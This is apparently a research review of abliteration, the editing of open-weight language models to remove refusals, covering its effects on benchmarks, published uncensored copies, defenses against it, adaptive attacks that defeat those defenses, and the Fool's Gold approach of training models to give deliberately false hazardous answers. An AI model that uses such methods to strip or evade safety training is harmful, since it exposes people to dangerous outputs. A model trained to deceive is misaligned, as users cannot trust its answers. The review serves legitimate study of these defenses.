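| Zephyr 7B | 2 | 0.076 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 16 | 0.043 |
| Mistral 7B | 16 | 0.317 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24 | 0.056 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 25 | 0.210 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 25 | 0.248 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 42 | 1.646 |
| StableLM 2 12B | 54 | 1.605 |

Within one model, removing more refusals usually means more divergence, but across these eight models, the ones that Heretic changed most kept the most refusals, with a correlation of 0.87. Young interprets this as a sign that some models resist the edit. But Qwen 2.5 and StableLM account for most of the pattern, and without them the correlation is only about 0.3.

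Zephyr's result is also hard to interpret. Young suggests that training by preference optimization alone, without reinforcement learning, made the model easier to abliterate. But Zephyr's developers trained it without explicit attention to safety, so it may have had few refusals to remove, and Young doesn't report how often it refused before the edit.

### Benchmark scores before and after

Young had benchmark scores from before and after the edit for three models. He used MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag, a test of common sense in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. The changes are in percentage points:

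| Model | Tool | MMLU | GSM8K | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | Heretic | −0.49 | −4.47 | −0.22 |
| DeepSeek 7B | DECCP | −0.39 | −0.99 | +0.15 |
| DeepSeek 7B | ErisForge | −0.01 | −0.23 | −0.15 |
| Mistral 7B | Heretic | −0.28 | −0.15 | +0.08 |
| Mistral 7B | DECCP | −0.76 | −0.91 | −0.16 |
| Mistral 7B | ErisForge | −0.32 | −0.23 | +0.07 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | Heretic | −1.56 | −18.81 | −1.54 |
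| Yi 1.5 9B | DECCP | −0.69 | +1.51 | −0.75 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | ErisForge | −0.03 | −0.38 | −0.16 |

Heretic lowered GSM8K scores by an average of 7.81 points, but none of the three models had a loss close to that. Mistral's score barely changed, while Yi lost more than a quarter of its original score. DECCP's average change of −0.13 points comes from two losses of about a point and one gain of 1.51. A single GSM8K score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so Yi's loss under Heretic can't be due to chance, and DeepSeek's probably isn't either. Most of the other changes on this test could be due to chance.

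Young concludes that the two simpler tools, DECCP and ErisForge, preserved capability better. That is true of the edited models he tested, but he doesn't report how often the ones edited with these two tools still refused requests. An edit that removes fewer refusals will often do less damage, so the comparison can't show whether these tools were more precise or just weaker. Each result also comes from a single run.

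KL divergence predicted these losses poorly, as in Young's later study. DeepSeek had the lowest divergence of all eight models but lost 4.47 points on GSM8K. Mistral lost 0.15 points, though its divergence was seven times as high.

### Why arithmetic can suffer more than recall

Young offers two explanations for the large losses on GSM8K, though he tested neither. One is that a math problem takes several steps, so a small error early on can spoil everything after it. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. It then solves the whole problem with probability

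$$p^5.$$

At $p = 0.93$ this is about 0.70, and at $p = 0.88$ it is about 0.53. A loss of 5 points per step becomes a loss of 17 points per problem, close to Yi's loss. Accuracy on a single-step question would fall by only 5 points.

This explains how a little damage can grow, but not why Heretic damaged Yi and not Mistral. Young also suggests that refusal and mathematical reasoning share some internal representations. If they do, removing Yi's refusals with any tool should hurt its arithmetic, but DECCP left its GSM8K score intact. That may be evidence against the idea, or DECCP may have removed fewer of Yi's refusals than Heretic did.

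Young also used strict scoring, which gives no credit for a correct answer in the wrong format. He doesn't report a more lenient score, so formatting errors could account for some of Yi's loss.

A stable MMLU score is weak evidence that an edit did no harm. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026), a study of refusals in cybersecurity, reports that every model preserved its MMLU score at every edit strength. But Yi lost 1.56 points on MMLU and 18.81 on GSM8K, so a study that ran only MMLU would have missed nearly all the damage. Arditi and colleagues also ran GSM8K and found only small changes, as did Labonne in the model he edited and then retrained. Their results are better evidence that an edit can preserve arithmetic ability, but they don't guarantee it for another model or tool.

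### Twenty-three versions of one Gemma model

Published copies vary even more than Young's three models. Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 E4B*, an undated and unreviewed comparison by a single developer, compares the weights of 23 modified versions of a Google model with those of the original, which has about 4.5 billion parameters. The developer chose popular and recent copies on Hugging Face. The model's weights are stored in 719 arrays, and the edits changed between 21 (2.9%) and 381 (53.0%) of them.

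The table groups the versions by the share of arrays changed and gives the range of score changes in percentage points. TruthfulQA here means the version of the test with one correct option per question.

| Versions | Arrays changed | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | IFEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 limited edits | 2.9–21.1% | −2.13 to +0.25 | +0.15 to +2.05 | −6.10 to 0.00 | −8.20 to −0.74 |
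| 4 fine-tunes | 40.9% | −12.46 to −2.79 | −26.54 to −3.64 | −14.60 to −2.77 | −6.25 to −1.72 |
| 4 broad edits | 51.9–53.0% | −11.66 to +0.18 | −20.93 to +0.23 | −14.42 to −1.48 | −11.51 to −0.49 |

The number of changed arrays matters less than how much each one changes. Two of the broad edits changed the same 381 arrays, but the average change was 7.5 times larger in one than in the other. The model with the larger changes was badly damaged. The model with the smaller changes kept its benchmark scores, but it also kept all of its refusals.

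All 15 limited edits scored above the original on GSM8K, and Abliterlitics concludes that abliteration can improve math. A simpler possible explanation is that the original scored low by chance. Every gain is measured against that one score, which has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so a score one point too low would make every edited version seem to have improved. The developer attributes the gains to abliteration shortening the model's reasoning, but the version with the largest gain wrote longer answers than the original.

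TruthfulQA scores fell in all 23 versions. As before, the comparison relies on a single baseline, but that can't explain losses of 8 points, and earlier tests of other models also found drops on this benchmark. Scores on IFEval, the instruction-following test, didn't improve in any version. Many of the limited edits therefore look harmless on MMLU-Pro and GSM8K but somewhat harmful on TruthfulQA and IFEval.

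Strict scoring made some of the damage look worse than it was. One fine-tuned version scored 60.4% on GSM8K when Abliterlitics required the standard answer format and 81.0% when it accepted the last number in the response. This version could still do much of the arithmetic but often didn't give the answer in the required format. The most damaged of the broadly edited versions scored 71.0% even with lenient scoring, so it had lost some of its ability to solve the problems.

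Two of the versions in the comparison turned out to have identical weights, yet they scored 0.45 points apart on GSM8K, and one answered three more of the 400 harmful requests than the other. Differences that small therefore don't show that any two versions behave differently.

The developer also discloses several mistakes, such as using outdated results for the original model, which made one divergence figure about 600 times too high. The corrections make the final numbers more credible, but nobody else seems to have checked those numbers. The KL divergences on the model cards were based on different prompts or calculations, so readers can't use them to compare models. One card's value was 89 times lower than the developer measured, and another's was 33 times higher.

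### Copies that were something else

Four of the 23 versions were fine-tunes rather than abliterations. One, trained on reasoning from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 34.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. Another, trained on 2,300 worked answers from Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Opus, answered 40.0%. Neither figure is much higher than the original model's 30.8%. A third fine-tune added role-play training to a model that someone had already abliterated.

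Another version was made with the same kind of edit as abliteration, but its maker targeted neutral hedging instead of refusals. It answered 33.5% of the harmful requests. The version with many small changes was said to derive from an uncensored model, but it refused exactly as often as the original. Abliterlitics counts four versions as something other than abliterations in one passage and eight in another, depending on whether it classifies them by what the edit did or by which arrays changed.

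The 23 versions on the model hub were not all independent attempts. Two were identical, with one publisher crediting the other, and two more were almost the same, though neither publisher mentioned the other. Averaging the scores of all 23 would therefore count some edits twice.

The most downloaded version, which carries the OBLITERATUS name, was among the most damaged. It had 796,331 downloads when the developer checked, while the next most downloaded had 55,337. It lost 20.93 points on GSM8K and still answered only 72.0% of the harmful requests.

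### Broken answers and leftover disclaimers

Damage can also make a model give empty or unfinished responses. The original Gemma gave neither on the 400 HarmBench requests, with a limit of 8,096 tokens per response. The most downloaded version gave 24 empty responses and 39 that were cut off at the limit, and one fine-tune had 90 cut off. Each of the 15 limited edits had eight or fewer such failures.

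These counts are only a rough measure of incoherence, since a long answer can be sensible and a short one can be nonsense. Empty responses also complicate the refusal figures, because Abliterlitics sorts all 400 responses into refusals and compliance. If the empty ones are counted as refusals, a broken model appears to refuse more than it does.

Edited models also often keep adding disclaimers to their answers. Young used a classifier that separates disclaimers from refusals on 900 responses that six abliterated models gave to harmful prompts. The share of responses with disclaimers ranged from 12.0% for Zephyr to 37.3% for DeepSeek. His keyword search labeled 27.8% of the 900 responses as refusals, while the classifier labeled 4.3%. Of the responses that the keyword search flagged, the classifier labeled only one in nine as refusals.

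The gap was widest for Qwen 2.5 7B, where the keywords flagged half of the responses as refusals and the classifier flagged none. Qwen 2.5 7B is also one of the two models behind the apparent link between refusals and divergence. Many of its 42 refusals may have been answers with a warning attached, although they came from a different set of prompts. The classifier can make mistakes too, and Young didn't have people check its labels.

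The disclaimers that remain in an edited model annoy its users, but they also show that removing refusals doesn't remove everything safety training taught. Other trained tendencies can also survive. Young cites a study in which abliteration didn't remove a bias that depended on the script a text was written in.

### More optimistic decisions

The tests described so far measure refusals or the ability to give correct answers. An edit might also change a model's inclinations when it wouldn't refuse and no answer is clearly right. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested this with stock market bets, comparing a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model to the abliterated copies that huihui-ai had published.

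Each model played the research director of a fund. It read a fixed set of analysts' briefs and a debate about one company, then predicted whether the share price would go up or down. Fafuła used 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks and asked for every prediction five times. This made 5,400 decisions per model and 21,600 in all, and the original models never refused.

The abliterated Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 16.0), and the abliterated Qwen 7.4 points more often (5.0 to 9.7). Fafuła had registered this hypothesis before collecting the data, which makes a chance result among many comparisons less likely. The market rose during the period, but both versions of each model were given the same material, and the difference also appeared in weeks when the market fell.

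Other changes varied more between the two models. After abliteration, Gemma's average stated confidence in its decisions fell by 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Qwen's rose by 0.109. The original Qwen chose a time horizon of one week in about 95% of its decisions and the abliterated Qwen in about 55%, while Gemma's horizon barely changed. When the models had to admit a weakness in their own decisions, both abliterated copies wrote more but used words of doubt less often. The rate fell from 3.68 to 2.73 per 100 words in Gemma and from 3.46 to 1.29 in Qwen.

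The optimism didn't improve the models' predictions. None of the four beat the market, and the edited Gemma seemed to do better in rising weeks but did worse in falling ones. The models still followed instructions, and every response had the required format, although the share of the edited Gemma's responses that named a specific price or level that would change its prediction fell from 95% to 85%.

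The original models' real opinion might have been suppressed until the edit released it. Fafuła argues against this explanation on the grounds that there were no refusals to remove, and that removing an inhibition should make a model more confident, whereas Gemma became less confident. The first argument is hasty, because plain ablation also changes the activations for harmless prompts. That change might explain the shift in either model, but Fafuła didn't measure the activations.

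A more serious gap is the lack of a control edit. If removing a random direction of the same size also made the models optimistic, the cause would be disturbing the weights in general, not removing refusal. The study is also a draft by an independent researcher who built the stock simulator himself, and it covers only one publisher's edits, one task and one language (Polish). The study is good evidence that these two copies differ from their originals in more than refusal, but it is unknown how far the optimism extends to other decisions.

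Fafuła also found two errors that could have been mistaken for effects of abliteration. In a pilot, he had compared two models compressed with different software, and the clean experiment overturned the pilot's main finding. Later he noticed that the abliterated Gemma came with an outdated chat template that garbled the instructions, so he discarded the run and repeated it with the original model's template. People who download a modified model get all of its files, including any mistakes unrelated to the edit.

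### Code models that comply and fail

A model that has stopped refusing may still be unable to do what it is asked. In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) separated willingness from ability by asking models to add a known type of database vulnerability to safe Python code, a task that safety-trained models often refuse. They wanted to know whether such models could produce labeled examples for training vulnerability detectors.

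The study used three sizes of Qwen 2.5 Coder and 70 pieces of safe code, 20 of them longer web applications and 50 short functions. The original and edited versions of each model tried every piece three times, making 1,260 attempts. Automatic detectors screened the results, and two of the researchers then checked everything flagged. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Code | Refused before the edit | Succeeded before | Succeeded after |
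|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Longer | 0.0 | 31.7 | 25.0 |
| 3 billion | Short | 6.7 | 50.0 | 48.0 |
| 7 billion | Longer | 73.3 | 21.7 | 90.0 |
| 7 billion | Short | 4.7 | 94.0 | 89.3 |
| 14 billion | Longer | 100.0 | 0.0 | 88.3 |
| 14 billion | Short | 100.0 | 0.0 | 96.7 |

After the edit, only the smallest model still refused, and only 1.7% of the time on longer code. The two larger models succeeded nearly every time, so they already had the ability before the edit but had refused to use it. The smallest model had rarely refused before the edit and did no better after it. It often copied the safe code with an added comment or changed the wrong part, because of its own limits rather than the edit.

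Carleo and colleagues conclude that the edit preserved capability. At least 93% of the edited models' responses contained valid Python, but this is an easy test, and the researchers had already excluded edited models that failed a check of fluency and valid code. The three rows in which the original model rarely refused are a better test, because there the edit had few refusals to remove. Success rates fell in all three, by 2.0 to 6.7 points. Each drop is small enough to be chance, so the data are consistent with either no damage or a small amount.

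The KL divergences were between 1.39 and 1.57, higher than the 1.10 of the most damaged Gemma copy. The researchers take the similar values across the three model sizes as a sign that capability survived, but values can be similar and still all be high. The two studies may have calculated divergence differently, however, and the two larger models did the task nearly every time despite the high values.

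### Losing refusals that were warranted

Defenders of abliteration often argue that models refuse legitimate security work. In *Ablating Safety* (2026), Isaac David and Arthur Gervais measured how much removing refusal helps with such work and how much more often it makes models comply with harmful requests. They tested three Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on 30 authorized defensive tasks, such as analyzing a software patch, and on 10 harmful requests that no legitimate evaluation would include.

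They removed the refusal direction while the models were running and left the weights alone. This matches the weight edit only when it is done at every layer and token, so the figures may not carry over exactly to abliterated models. These are the averages for the three models, all on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Intervention | Score on security tasks | Security tasks refused | Unsafe compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
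| None | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Random direction removed | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Refusal direction removed | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| Four refusal directions removed | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Removing the refusal direction raised the security score by 0.04 and increased unsafe compliance from 3 to 14 of 30 responses. Removing the random direction, a control that the stock market study lacked, reduced refusals of security tasks just as much, so that reduction was probably not specific to the refusal direction. Removing the random direction left unsafe compliance unchanged, so removing the refusal direction probably caused the increase in unsafe compliance.

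The small gain in the security score is uncertain. In a pilot with fewer prompts, the same intervention lowered the score of all three Qwen models by 0.08 to 0.12. The models refused only 17% of the security tasks before the intervention, so any method of removing refusals could recover little. Most of their failures came from a lack of relevant knowledge. When David and Gervais trained small add-ons to the models on 240 examples of security work, the score rose to 0.87, while unsafe compliance rose only to 0.13, though the training examples may have resembled the test tasks.

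Surprisingly, in the row with four directions, removing more of the refusal signal did not increase unsafe compliance, and it barely improved the security score. The result held up when the researchers repeated the test on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but the test used only 10 harmful requests and automatic scoring by fixed rules, so it doesn't show that the method is safe.

The published Gemma copies lost more warranted refusals. The original model answered one of HarmBench's 56 requests about chemical and biological harm. The copies with limited edits each answered between 25 and all 56, excluding the copy whose maker had targeted hedging. The judge model recorded whether each version complied, not whether its answers were correct, and a Gemma model this small may well answer such requests incorrectly.

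An edit can also target refusals of one kind of request. In one experiment in *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, such an edit reduced the refusal rate for those requests to 7%, while the model still refused 44% of requests in the closest other category, privacy violations.

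## Training models to keep refusing after the edit

Developers can defend a model against abliteration before they release its weights. Most published defenses either train the model to keep refusing after the refusal direction is removed or make that direction harder to measure.

### Longer refusals

Many chat models word nearly all their refusals the same way. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) show Llama 2 7B opening with "I cannot provide" whether the request concerns public Wi-Fi, shoplifting or a cryptocurrency wallet. They suspect that this uniformity makes refusal easy to remove. If almost every harmful prompt leads to the same short response, the model can produce it from almost the same internal signal, and one direction captures most of that signal.

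The researchers' defense is to train the model on longer, three-part refusals. For example, when asked how to spoof email addresses, the model explains neutrally what spoofing is, declines to provide techniques, and then gives ethical reasons. Because most of such a response depends on the topic, the researchers expect the refusal signal to spread over more dimensions.

Using more dimensions isn't enough by itself. A signal can involve thousands of entries of the residual stream and still lie along one direction, in which case the edit removes all of it. The signal has to differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose there are $n$ equally common kinds of harmful prompt, whose signals are equally strong and perpendicular to one another. Removing the average direction leaves each signal with a fraction

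$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{1}{n}}$$

of its length. That is nothing for one kind and 87% for four.

Abu Shairah and colleagues collected 4,289 harmful prompts from public datasets and had GPT-4o write the extended refusals. They added 5,711 ordinary instructions with helpful answers, for a total of 10,000 examples, and fine-tuned three small models on them. For each fine-tuned model, they computed new refusal directions and chose the direction whose removal reduced refusal most while keeping at least 70% of the responses coherent. They tested the models on 550 harmful questions.

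| Model | Refused before the edit (%) | Refused after (%) | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0 | 20.7 | 47.5 | 46.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, extended refusals | 100.0 | 92.7 | 46.4 | 41.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 93.1 | 15.1 | 65.6 | 64.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, extended refusals | 100.0 | 90.9 | 65.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 93.8 | 13.6 | 60.9 | 59.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, extended refusals | 100.0 | 96.7 | 59.6 | 54.4 |

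According to the abstract, abliteration lowered refusal rates by at most 10% in the defended models and by 70–80% in the others. The table shows drops of 3 to 9 percentage points for the defended models and 78 to 80 points for the others. The training lowered MMLU scores by 0.6 to 1.3 points and made the models slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. It also makes refusals wordier, which the researchers acknowledge could bother users.

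Abliterating a defended model did more damage than abliterating an ordinary one in two of the three cases. The researchers take this as a sign that refusal had become intertwined with the model's other functions. But the 3-billion-parameter Qwen lost only half a point on MMLU and still refused 90.9% of the time, so a defense can apparently work without intertwining them.

The refusal figures come from a judge model that sorted responses into safe and unsafe. If an edited model gave the neutral overview but left out the refusal, the judge could still count the response as a refusal. A second classifier, Llama Guard 3, gave similar results, between 89.3% and 94.6%, but it also measures safety rather than refusal. The figures are therefore good evidence that the edited models rarely gave harmful answers, but weaker evidence that they still refused.

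The evidence for the researchers' explanation is less convincing. They measured the distance between a model's average internal states for harmful and harmless prompts, and found that the edit reduced it by a smaller proportion in the defended models. In Llama 2, however, the distance after the edit was 83.3 without the defense and 61.0 with it. The undefended model had mostly stopped refusing despite the larger distance, so distance alone can't explain the difference in refusals.

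The study also has no comparison model trained on the same prompts with short refusals, so it is unclear how much of the protection came from the longer format and how much from training on 4,289 additional refusal examples.

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) provides some separate support for the idea that uniform wording is a weakness. The study varied how refusals in the training data begin. With 8 different openings, ablation lowered the refusal rate by as much as 55 percentage points at the most vulnerable moment in training. With 16, the largest drop was 37.5 points. In both cases, vulnerability peaked when the model first reached its highest refusal rate, then declined, so these drops may overstate the weakness of a finished model.

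The study links this to the stable rank of the training updates, a measure of how evenly they are spread over different directions. If the strengths along those directions are $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, the stable rank is

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

The stable rank is about 1.1 for strengths of 3 and 1, and 2 for strengths of 3 and 3. More varied openings generally raised the stable rank, as expected if uniform refusals concentrate the signal.

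### Refusing while the direction is missing

*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) proposed a defense against removal of the refusal direction, called ReFAT, although Abu Shairah and colleagues later wrote that they knew of no earlier work addressing the problem. ReFAT fine-tunes a model on refusals and, in some training passes, removes the refusal direction from the activations for harmful requests. The model must still produce the refusal, so it has to learn to recognize harm from the information that remains. Because training keeps changing the model, the researchers recomputed the direction every four steps.

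They tested ReFAT by removing the refusal direction while the models were running. The table shows how often the models then gave harmful answers. "Ordinary refusal training" means training on the same refusal examples without removing the direction.

| Model | No defense (%) | Ordinary refusal training (%) | ReFAT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3 | 50.8 | 10.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6 | 70.0 | 21.1 |
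| Gemma 7B | 92.8 | 44.2 | 18.8 |

MMLU scores changed by 0.7 points or less. The middle column shows the effect of training on more refusals of the usual kind, a comparison the extended-refusal study lacks. This training hardly helped Llama but halved the attack's success in Gemma, so additional refusal training could account for part of Abu Shairah and colleagues' result.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, developed a related method called DeepRefusal. They calculate one direction in advance and remove it at random places during training. An activation $h$ becomes

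$$h' = h - Q\,M\,r\,r^{\top}h,$$

where $Q$ is drawn once for a layer and $M$ separately for each token. Each is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. At $p = 0.5$, the setting they chose, any particular activation loses the direction a quarter of the time. Some training examples also start with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, from which the model has to return to refusing.

Xie and colleagues report that DeepRefusal lowers attack success by about 95% overall, counting several kinds of jailbreak and removal of the refusal direction. For removal alone, attack success fell from 92.5% to 0.2% in Llama 3 8B and from 78.9% to zero in Gemma 7B. In Llama 2 7B it fell less, from 90.4% to 36.9%.

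The protection depends strongly on $p$. In a separate set of runs on Llama 3, removal succeeded 73.5% of the time at $p = 0.3$ and 3.3% at $p = 0.5$. Higher values also made the model refuse more harmless requests. On a set of deliberately tricky ones, it refused 28.5% at $p = 0.5$ and 49.5% at $p = 1$. Even at $p = 0.5$, Llama 3's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational quality scored out of 10, fell from 6.89 to 5.94.

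The two teams disagree about whether to update the refusal direction during training. When Xie and colleagues recomputed it as Yu and colleagues had done, removal succeeded 75.8% of the time in Llama 3 8B, whereas Yu and colleagues had reported 10.4% for the same model. The teams used different training data and settings, so these results don't show which approach is better, but they suggest that seemingly minor details can make this kind of defense fail.

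### Hiding the direction

Other defenses try to mislead whoever is measuring the activations. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, edits the weights so that the model writes its refusal signal along a random vector, or alias. With one direction $r$ and one alias $a$, a matrix that writes to the residual stream becomes

$$W' = W - r\,r^{\top}W + a\,r^{\top}W.$$

The first two terms are ordinary abliteration. The third adds the removed amount back along the alias, $a$. For example, if $r = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $a = (0.2, -0.1)$, an output of $(5, 0)$ has an amount of 3 along $r$. Ordinary abliteration changes the output to $(3.2, -2.4)$, and adding $3a$ gives $(3.8, -2.7)$. Truong then adjusts the later matrices that read from the stream so that their outputs stay roughly the same.

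The gains are hard to compare with those of other defenses because Truong reports a refusal score instead of a percentage. After abliteration, Llama 3 8B scored 7.85 with the defense and 5.69 without it. Gemma 2 9B scored −1.31 with the defense and −16.01 without it, but the defended model had scored 7.20 before abliteration, so the edit still removed much of its refusal. The defense also reduced Gemma's GSM8K score from 56.2% to 33.6%.

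A decoy direction leaves the real signal in place and adds a larger one. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) repurpose a few neurons that contribute little to the model's output, so that on harmful prompts they write a large signal perpendicular to the refusal direction. Suppose the real difference between harmful and harmless prompts is $(3, 0)$ and the decoy adds $(0, 30)$. An attacker who measures this difference gets $(3, 30)$, which has a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with the real refusal direction.

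Low similarity doesn't guarantee protection. If every harmful prompt contained the refusal signal and the decoy in the same proportion, removing the measured direction would remove both. Muhamed and colleagues make the decoy grow roughly with the square of the refusal signal, so the proportion varies between prompts. Three simpler linear defenses they tried failed 68% to 92% of the time once an attacker measured the direction again.

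The decoy lowered the attack success rate of standard removal on Llama 3 8B from 85.1% to 1.8% and kept it below 10% in all six model families in the main comparison. One run takes about two minutes on a data-center GPU, compared with 1 to 15 hours for the trained defenses.

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, train the model to reduce the difference itself. For each prompt, they measure the amount of the activation along the refusal direction. They then minimize

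$$\frac{(\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}})^2}{\sigma^2_{\text{harmful}} + \sigma^2_{\text{harmless}}},$$

where $\mu$ is the average amount and $\sigma^2$ its variance. With averages of 8 and 3 and variances of 4 and 1, the ratio is 5. If training moves the averages to 4 and 3, it falls to 0.2. Shrinking all the activations wouldn't help, because the numerator and denominator would shrink equally.

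Erasing the difference completely could erase refusal too, so the training also rewards the model for keeping its original refusals and helpful answers. In Qwen 2.5 7B, INSEP reduced the average harm score after standard abliteration from 0.80 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### False answers behind the refusal

*Fool's Gold* (2026) assumes that an attacker will remove the refusals and tries to make the edited model's hazardous answers useless. The researchers simulate the attack during training and teach the attacked model to falsify one critical element when it answers a hazardous request. Separate training objectives keep the released model refusing such requests and behaving normally otherwise. Seven models met the researchers' registered criteria for efficacy and utility, but Qwen 3.5 9B did not.

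Giving a false answer has an advantage over any defense of refusal itself, because it is harder to detect. A keyword count would score the false answer as a successful attack, and so might a judge model that rates how specific and convincing it is. The attacker would need independent knowledge to find the error, and knowing that a model might make such errors could make all its hazardous answers less useful.

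The drawback is that developers would be training a model to deceive under certain conditions. Someone who downloads an abliterated copy may not know it was trained this way, and some people have legitimate reasons to use one, such as testing the security of their own systems. If the model refused, they would know to look elsewhere, but they could mistake a plausible false answer for a correct one. In chemistry or medicine, a wrong detail could injure the user or someone nearby. Safety researchers who remove refusals to find out what a model knows could also underestimate its abilities.

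These drawbacks are easiest to justify for a narrow set of requests, such as instructions for mass-casualty weapons, where few people need an answer and a correct answer could be catastrophic. They are much harder to justify for ordinary cybersecurity or drug questions, since harmful and legitimate requests often look alike.

### Safety training from the start

The defenses above change a model that has already learned to refuse. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) instead examines models whose developers built safety into the pretraining data. Abliteration easily neutralized training that relied only on refusals, or only on rewriting unsafe text in a safer form. A combination of filtering, rewriting, tags and refusals held up better. Like extended refusals, the combination gives the model several sources of caution.

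The study doesn't support relying on any one ingredient, and a developer has to make these choices before the most expensive stage of training.

### When the attacker adapts

Most of the results so far come from attacks chosen by the defense's own developers. Abu Shairah and colleagues measured the refusal direction again in each defended model, which is a fairer test than reusing the old one, but they applied the same basic edit. An attacker who knows about a defense can choose a different edit or keep adjusting the original.

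Muhamed and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests for which each attack succeeded. The figure for Heretic is the highest rate among 200 candidate edits. In the adapted attack, the attacker repeatedly revised the removal for the defended model, and the figure is the highest rate at any stage. Circuit Breakers and RepBend are general safety defenses that train a model to change its internal states for harmful content.

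| Defense | Standard removal | Heretic | Adapted removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 88.7 | Not reported |
| ReFAT | 4.4 | 85.3 | 60 |
| RepBend | 4.8 | 1.3 | 58 |
| Circuit Breakers | 1.1 | 24.0 | 75 |
| Decoy directions | 1.8 | 18.0 | 65 |

The last figure in the decoy row is for a version with more varied decoys, so the row doesn't describe a single model. All four defenses looked strong against standard removal, but each failed more than half the time against the adapted attack. ReFAT did worst against Heretic, whose users don't need to know which defense they are facing.

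The attacks had side effects. By the last stage of the adapted attack, the model with decoys scored 5.82 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.89 for the original Llama. A defense that leaves an attacker with a worse model has some value even if it doesn't preserve refusal.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that safeguards built to resist harmful fine-tuning failed against other threats. It is largely untested whether defenses built for other threats can resist fine-tuning, since Xie, Muhamed, Brugere and their colleagues all left it out of their evaluations.

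Brugere and colleagues retested several rival defenses on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used five attacks, including Heretic, and combined harm, response quality and MMLU into one score. ReFAT scored below the undefended model in five of the eight. ART, a defense from the fine-tuning paper that also simulates abliteration during training, scored below it in two. Truong's aliases produced very low harm scores in Qwen 2.5 7B, partly because only 54% of the responses were coherent.

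INSEP had the highest average score, but its developers designed the test and ran the rival methods at their default settings. The attacks also shared many prompts with INSEP's training, although Brugere and colleagues report that the defense still worked when the prompts were separate. They didn't test attacks that optimize a new direction for the defended model. The poor results for ReFAT are more credible because Muhamed and colleagues also found that its protection varied widely, with standard refusal removal succeeding 0% of the time in Yi 1.5 9B and 57.6% in Mistral 7B.

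Neither comparison included extended-refusal training. It has been tested on only three small models and against one kind of edit, so the results show that it can work but not that it would stop a determined attacker.

In their studies, Abu Shairah, Yu, Xie, Muhamed, Brugere and their colleagues don't name any major released model that uses their defenses. They all worked with models that were already public. Young didn't measure how developers had implemented refusal in the models he studied, so the resistance he found in some newer models isn't evidence that their developers had adopted one of these defenses. A developer would have to apply the defense before a model's first release, because anyone with the original weights can abliterate those instead.

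## Removing political censorship from Chinese models

Several of the strongest open-weight model families come from Chinese developers, and many of these models refuse political questions as well as dangerous ones. A question about the killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989 may get the same kind of apology as a request for help with fraud. Abliteration can remove political refusals, but some of the censorship remains even in models labeled "uncensored".

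### What the rules require

China's 2023 rules for generative AI apply to services offered to the public. As Ko (2026) explains in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, these services must follow "core socialist values" and may not produce material that encourages separatism or weakens national unity. According to ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, developers must also undergo a security evaluation and register their algorithms with the internet regulator before release.

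A more detailed 2024 standard, TC260-003, lists more than 30 safety risks, according to a summary reproduced by the developer Leonard Lin in *Evaling and unaligning Chinese LLM censorship*. Some of these risks, such as disclosing personal information, also concern regulators elsewhere. Other parts of the standard cover how a model should answer questions about China's history and political system.

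Developers must keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, and their models may refuse no more than 5% of benign test prompts, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, from the think tank CEIAS. The 5% limit may encourage developers to train approved answers instead of refusals. But CEIAS points out that a model can meet the limit and still refuse many harmless questions that touch on sensitive subjects. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had completed registration.

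### Refusals, official answers and filters

A user of a Chinese model can run into a refusal, an official answer or a filter. In a refusal, the model declines to answer, as when Alibaba's Qwen 2 replied that it couldn't provide answers on political matters. An official answer gives the government's position. Asked about Taiwan's political status, the same model said that Taiwan "has never been a country, but an inseparable part of China". A test that detects refusals by keyword would count that answer as compliance because it contains no apology.

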